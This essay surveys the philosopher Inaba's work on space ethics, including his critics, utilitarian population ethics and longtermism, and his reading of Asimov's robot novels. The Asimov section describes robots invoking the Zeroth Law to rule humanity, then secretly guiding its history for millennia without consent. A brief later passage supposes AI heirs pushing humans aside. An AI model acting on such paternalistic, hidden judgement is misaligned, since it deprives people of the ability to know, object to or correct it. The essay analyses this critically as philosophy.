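Inaba developed these ideas alongside a small group of philosophers and scientists centred on Kyoto University. According to the JAXA report, the space ethics research group had thirteen members in November 2015, including Inaba, with Iseda as head and Nobutsugu Kanzaki as deputy. It first met that July to discuss *Nobody Owns the Moon* by the British philosopher Tony Milligan. The members had expected a large foreign literature but found very little. They hoped to become the first Japanese group to help found a new field of applied ethics instead of importing one. In the same report, the Kyoto ethicist Masahiko Mizutani calls Inaba's 2014 paper a pioneering work on how life in space might change human beings.

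Two grants followed, which KAKEN lists as Kanzaki's project at Nanzan University on the foundations of space ethics (2016–2018) and Kureha's wider project (2018–2022). Under the first, Inaba published *宇宙倫理学入門* (*Introduction to Space Ethics*, 2016), subtitled "Do Artificial Intelligences Dream of Space Colonies?" In 2018 he spoke at two international meetings on the parallels between space ethics and robot ethics. In 2022 he gave an invited talk on Hannah Arendt's view of space development to a Japanese society that studies her work. Arendt had warned in 1963 that looking at Earth from outside could lead people to treat human affairs as mere mechanism.

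In the book, Inaba asks what kind of space settlement liberal moral philosophy could accept. He moves from space colonies to interstellar travel and robots, then returns to science fiction and liberalism. Hirotsugu Ohba (2018), a colleague in the same research group, reviewed the book in the journal *社会と倫理* and praised it for extending applied ethics into the far future and for connecting space with AI. But he thought it was too narrow for an introduction and said it should have been called an ethics of space settlement.

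His main criticisms concern liberalism:

- Liberal states have always been liberal plus something else, and it was the something else, such as nationalism, that drove space programmes.
- Liberalism may hold governments back but encourage private ventures, whose founders could set rules that favour themselves over later arrivals.
- Liberalism may have a use-by date. In a spacecraft where one careless person can kill everybody, people may not be able to have the freedoms they enjoy on Earth.

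In the 2014 paper, Inaba assumed a liberal order both as a limit on what he would accept and as a forecast of what societies would be like. Ohba's first point undermines only the forecast. The second holds even if Inaba is right that few people will go, since a handful of early settlers could be enough to set the rules. Inaba had partly anticipated the third, warning in 2014 that forced labour could return in remote outposts that nobody could easily inspect or help. Ohba goes further and doubts that liberal rights would work there even among people of goodwill.

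Masashi Takeshita (2024), a researcher in AI and ethics, raised another difficulty in *自己紹介&『宇宙・動物・資本主義』へのコメント*, a commentary on Inaba's collected dialogues. Takeshita wrote that the moral theory in the 2016 book looked like an ethics for rational beings who can talk to one another, and asked what place animals had in it. The same question applies to the sheepdog-like robots that Inaba expects to be most common.

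### A vicious circle

In *「コンタクト・パラドックス」とその同類たち* ("The 'Contact Paradox' and Its Relatives"), a paper from 2022 or later, Inaba raises a further problem with his earlier suggestion that modified humans or artificial persons might settle space voluntarily even in a free society. Large-scale settlement would require many such beings to exist already, yet he can think of hardly any demand for them apart from settlement. He calls this a kind of vicious circle. One way out is that people might flee to distant colonies if Earth became totalitarian, since communication delays would protect them from surveillance.

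The later paper also weakens the reason for sending a humanlike robot to meet aliens. Any civilisation humans could contact would probably be far more advanced, and even a friendly one might do harm by accident. The science writer Keith Cooper's "contact paradox" is that people could best learn to make contact safely by making contact.

Inaba works out how much effort to put into contact. Let *r* be the resources spent, *P*(*r*) the chance of success and *E* the average benefit if contact succeeds. The best *r* maximizes *E* × *P*(*r*) − *r*. If *P*(*r*) = *r*/(1 + *r*), the answer is *r* = √*E* − 1. His example has many modest benefits, a few enormous ones and, for simplicity, no losses. The average benefit is about 1.65, so the best *r* is about 0.28. A cautious planner who uses the median benefit, 1, gets zero, and one who uses the most likely benefit, about 0.37, gets a negative number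 and should not try at all. In this example, the case for contact depends on the small chance of an enormous gain.

Inaba then questions an assumption behind these puzzles, that "humanity" will still be one thing when it faces them. Over thousands of years, its successors may split into biological and mechanical groups that are strange to one another. They would have to learn to live with these differences first, and this would prepare them for meeting aliens. If they kept sharing knowledge, the other groups could also learn from a disaster in one place, whereas on a single planet there may be no second try. Inaba also no longer rules out space settlement as a large business, because inventors since the industrial revolution have often made things that nobody had asked for and found customers afterwards.

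## Asimov's robots and the size of the human future

In his work on Isaac Asimov (1920–1992), the American writer whose stories shaped how people imagine robots, Inaba also asks whether humanity will remain one thing. In 2019 he published *銀河帝国は必要か?* (*Do We Need a Galactic Empire?*), which KAKEN lists with the subtitle "Robots and the Future of Humanity". He wrote the first draft of his English paper on Asimov in January 2019 and finished the paper in October 2022.

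Asimov began with two separate fictional worlds. In one, people settle nearby planets with the help of robots. In the other, the *Foundation* series, humans have filled the Galaxy with an empire modelled on Rome, and there are no robots or aliens. Inaba attributes the absence of aliens to Asimov's liberal politics, since readers would easily have taken a meeting between humans and aliens as a story about race. Asimov did not explain the absence of robots until the 1980s, when he joined the two worlds and had to say where the robots had gone.

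### From the Three Laws to hidden rule

Asimov's fictional engineers build three laws into their robots:

- A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
- It must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
- It must protect itself, unless that would break either of the other two.

In Asimov's stories of the 1940s and 1950s, robots are finished products, and if one behaves strangely, a human has usually miscalculated. By the 1970s he was writing about robots that learn and can therefore ask what their laws mean. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robots Daneel and Giskard together work out the Zeroth Law, which they rank above the others. It says that a robot may not harm humanity or, by doing nothing, let humanity come to harm.

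The Zeroth Law is much harder to apply. A robot can see that a man is drowning, but nobody can point to humanity in the same way, and Giskard admits that the word's meaning is unclear. If a robot could prevent a war by injuring one politician, the First Law would forbid it, but the Zeroth Law might require it, though only if the robot is right about the war and about what is good for humanity in the long run. In Inaba's reading, "humanity" is an abstraction, so somebody has to make these judgements, and in Asimov's world the robots make them without consulting people.

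The robots first decide to rule as benevolent dictators. Then they notice that people who have everything done for them grow weak, which also harms humanity, so they withdraw. But they cannot accept the risk that humans will die out, so Daneel secretly stays behind for twenty thousand years, intervening when he thinks it necessary. People run their own daily affairs, but the robots still make the final decision about what humanity needs. This may be worse than open rule in one respect, because people cannot object to a guardian they don't know exists.

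Inaba finds three concerns of present-day machine ethics in these stories. The first is that some machines now behave in ways people cannot predict or understand, although he thinks Asimov probably did not foresee machine learning. The second is the moral status of machines, which philosophers also discuss, if only as a theoretical problem. The third is domination by superior machines, which writers now discuss as superintelligence. Asimov dismissed this fear as a "Frankenstein complex" when he was young, but later returned to it through Daneel, who controls people because he takes his duty to protect them seriously, not because he is malicious or faulty.

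Takeshita questioned this choice of concerns in August 2024, at a bookshop event for *Space, Animals, Capitalism*. One part of that collection covers animals, robots and AI, and includes a conversation with the novelist Hirotaka Tobi and others about ethics that AI itself might create. Takeshita observed that the book deals mostly with worries about superintelligence and humanlike robots, whereas most AI researchers worry about biased algorithms and whether companies can explain and answer for their products. He considered calling these short-range problems and Inaba's middle- or long-range ones, but doubted that anyone could draw the line clearly, since some people expected superintelligence soon. The problems also overlap, because a customer who cannot find out why a bank's software refused a loan is already dealing with a machine that people do not understand.

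### Three futures

Inaba takes three possible futures from the robot novels. The Spacers live for centuries and expand through space with robots, while the Settlers have short lives and expand without them. The Solarians, an extreme group of Spacers, stay on one planet, where robots keep a tiny population comfortable and the society never changes.

In the novels the Settlers win, and their colonies become the Galactic Empire. Inaba thinks Asimov's case against the Spacers is weak. The case is that robots' service makes biological humans decline and that the Spacers despise the Settlers. But if robots can learn and create, a robot-led civilisation could still flourish, and people could use robots without despising anyone. Biological humans could reply that they would lose control of their own lives, however well the robots did. That is a good reply, but it is based on their rights rather than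 a fear that civilisation would stagnate.

Solaria interests him more, because Asimov rejects it with almost no argument. Its robots count only Solarians as human, so the First Law does not protect visitors. Inaba accepts that a closed world would tend towards such intolerance, but he finds nothing in the novels to explain why a community should not choose to stay small.

He connects this choice to a dispute within utilitarianism. Average utilitarians want the highest happiness per individual, regardless of how many individuals there are. Total utilitarians want the most total happiness, so they think a larger number of happy people makes a better world, other things being equal, and more people need more space. Inaba puts Solaria's population at ten thousand at most and the empire's on the order of a quadrillion. The happiness scores in the table are invented, and zero marks a life that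 is only just not worth living.

| | Solaria | Galactic Empire |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 1,000,000,000,000,000 |
| Average happiness | 90 | 60 |
| Total happiness | 900,000 | 60,000,000,000,000,000 |

An average utilitarian chooses Solaria and a total utilitarian chooses the empire, whose total is about 67 billion times larger. Total utilitarians face a problem, because they would have to choose the empire even if life there were dreary. If everyone in it scored 1, its total would still be more than a billion times Solaria's. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the "repugnant conclusion" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

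Inaba thinks there may be ways around it. In *世代間倫理の論じ方* ("How to Discuss Intergenerational Ethics"), a research note he wrote after the 2019 book, he cites papers by Kohei Kamaga and Makoto Suzuki that allow for lives with negative value. In one possible version, a life improves the world only if it scores above 10. Each life at 1 then counts as minus 9, and the dreary empire loses. But this version also ranks adding one person in agony, at minus 20, above adding ten people at 5, because the first counts as minus 30 and the second as minus 50. The title of Suzuki's paper, which translates roughly as "Between Repugnance and Sadism", fits this dilemma.

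The comparison also depends on which beings are counted. Inaba points out that utilitarians care about every being that can feel pleasure and pain, including some animals and perhaps some machines. In Asimov's *The Naked Sun*, about ten thousand robots serve each Solarian. If the robots had feelings and scored 20, Solaria's average would drop from 90 to about 20, and even an average utilitarian would prefer the empire.

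### Does diversity favour the empire?

Asimov's novels suggest one reason for a huge population. Their mathematicians predict history with "psychohistory", which needs so many people that individual surprises cancel out. Inaba asks whether this really takes a quadrillion people, and whether ten thousand could not manage their affairs individually. His doubt is statistically reasonable, because if people act independently, the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of their number. For ten thousand people, the error is 1% of the usual variation between individuals. For ten billion, slightly more than Earth's population, it is 0.001%, which already brings nearly all the benefit.

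Inaba suggests diversity as a better reason. People on many worlds would come to differ in both culture and body. Some people value such variety for itself, and a utilitarian can value it because a larger and more varied society should produce more art, discoveries and inventions, and so raise happiness both in total and per person. Inaba says this could count as an argument for total utilitarianism and against average utilitarianism.

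The argument can give both sides a reason to expand, but it cannot show which theory is right. If variety raised the empire's average from 60 to 95, average utilitarians would also choose the empire, and the two theories would agree. If it raised the average only to 80, they would still disagree. Inaba also compares societies that differ only in population, whereas Solaria is attractive because its people are so much happier to begin with.

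Distance may matter more than population size for diversity. A hundred separate worlds of ten thousand people each, a million in all, could turn out more varied than a quadrillion people under a single bureaucracy. Diversity is therefore a fairly good reason for spreading out, but not for filling the Galaxy with barely worthwhile lives.

### A posthuman society that does not know it

Inaba concludes that the characters in Asimov's saga already live in a posthuman society but do not know it, because the robots hide it from them. In the late novels, the robots reason, suffer and make choices much as humans do, and one of them, Daneel, has been guiding history all along. Asimov's Galaxy still looks old-fashioned beside posthuman novels like Greg Egan's, since unaltered humans cross it easily in faster-than-light ships. Inaba calls the saga a "self-deceptive" kind of posthuman fiction.

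This reading depends on counting the robots as humanity's successors. The human characters' bodies have hardly changed, so a reader who defines humanity by biology could describe the same events as a secret occupation.

In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel tries to solve the problem in the Zeroth Law by making humanity into something a robot could identify. He has already joined the inhabitants of the planet Gaia into a single mind. He asks a man named Trevize whether to do the same for the whole Galaxy, which would become "Galaxia". Trevize values individuals and dislikes Gaia, but he agrees because a divided humanity might lose a struggle with civilisations from other galaxies.

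Inaba first gives Trevize a better argument than the novel does. Kantians treat each person as a basic unit that nobody may merge into a larger whole. Parfit thought a person is made of smaller pieces of experience. On Parfit's view, Galaxia need not destroy anyone's pleasures, because one enormous mind could contain them all.

Inaba still rejects Galaxia, and he thinks a utilitarian can do so without adopting Kant's view of persons. Intelligent aliens could be happy or suffer too, so fusing humanity to defeat them repeats the prejudice of the Spacers and Solarians. Fusion would also end the diversity that makes expansion worthwhile. A signal takes about a hundred thousand years to cross the Galaxy, so no single mind could span it. A mind could span at most one planet, as Gaia does, and Inaba thinks that would differ little from Solaria.

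That leaves a choice between one closely integrated planet and a loose network of distant communities. In the research note, Inaba says he had already softened his doubts about settling space in his 2019 book, where he treated distant colonies as a possible refuge from a tightly controlled society. They would offer only partial protection, since ten thousand people sharing one air supply could still build a society like Solaria.

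### Extinction and humanity as a project

The 2016 and 2019 books left out perhaps the most popular reason for settling space, that a second home could save humanity from extinction. Inaba explains in the note that he did this deliberately, because he wanted to know whether a reasonably stable liberal society could justify settlement as a public project. He also thought the appeal to extinction was too powerful, since people could use it to justify almost anything.

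He then asks what would count as extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers permanent stagnation as well as dying out, and Inaba reads it as the risk of never reaching a posthuman civilisation. Bostrom and other transhumanists want technology to overcome human biological limits, and Inaba argues that their underlying aim is for individuals to live as long as possible, ideally for ever. He finds this aim far from common sense but consistent. This reading fits Bostrom's interest in life extension, but less well his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which argues from the vast number of people who could live in the future.

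Inaba's own answer adapts Parfit's account of personal survival. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is a chain of memories and other psychological links, which can be stronger or weaker. For humanity, Inaba proposes a chain in which each generation hands down its knowledge and culture and cares for the next. On this view, humanity is a project that people carry on, without a single stream of consciousness, and its later members might be AI systems or beings who could not have children with us. Inaba says that even if a mind like Galaxia appeared one day, it would be no concern of the generations before it.

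He is wary of letting the present generation define the project too narrowly. People do not fully know what they value or what is essential to being human, and eugenics shows how much harm they can do when they think they know. Scientists can usually correct a mistaken idea about a natural object, but a mistaken idea about humanity is more dangerous because people may act on it and damage humanity before they notice the error.

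Inaba's note comes close to longtermism. In *Save the Children's Children*, a review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher Julian Baggini describes longtermism as the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority of our time. Inaba expects to conclude that people should compare the futures now open to them and choose the one in which humanity flourishes most, with fairness between the generations within that future coming second. Takeshita complains that longtermists neglect animals and that MacAskill's book hardly discusses them. The simplest measure in Inaba's note, population multiplied by average happiness, also leaves out animals if it counts only humans and their heirs.

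His definition of survival also sets few conditions on those heirs. It requires earlier generations to care for later ones, but does not clearly require the heirs to care for those who came before. If AI systems learned everything people had to teach and then pushed them aside, humanity could still count as having survived. Inaba also takes from Bostrom the worry that evolution and technology may not preserve consciousness. In that case, the heirs could carry on human knowledge without feeling anything, and there would be no happiness for a utilitarian to count.
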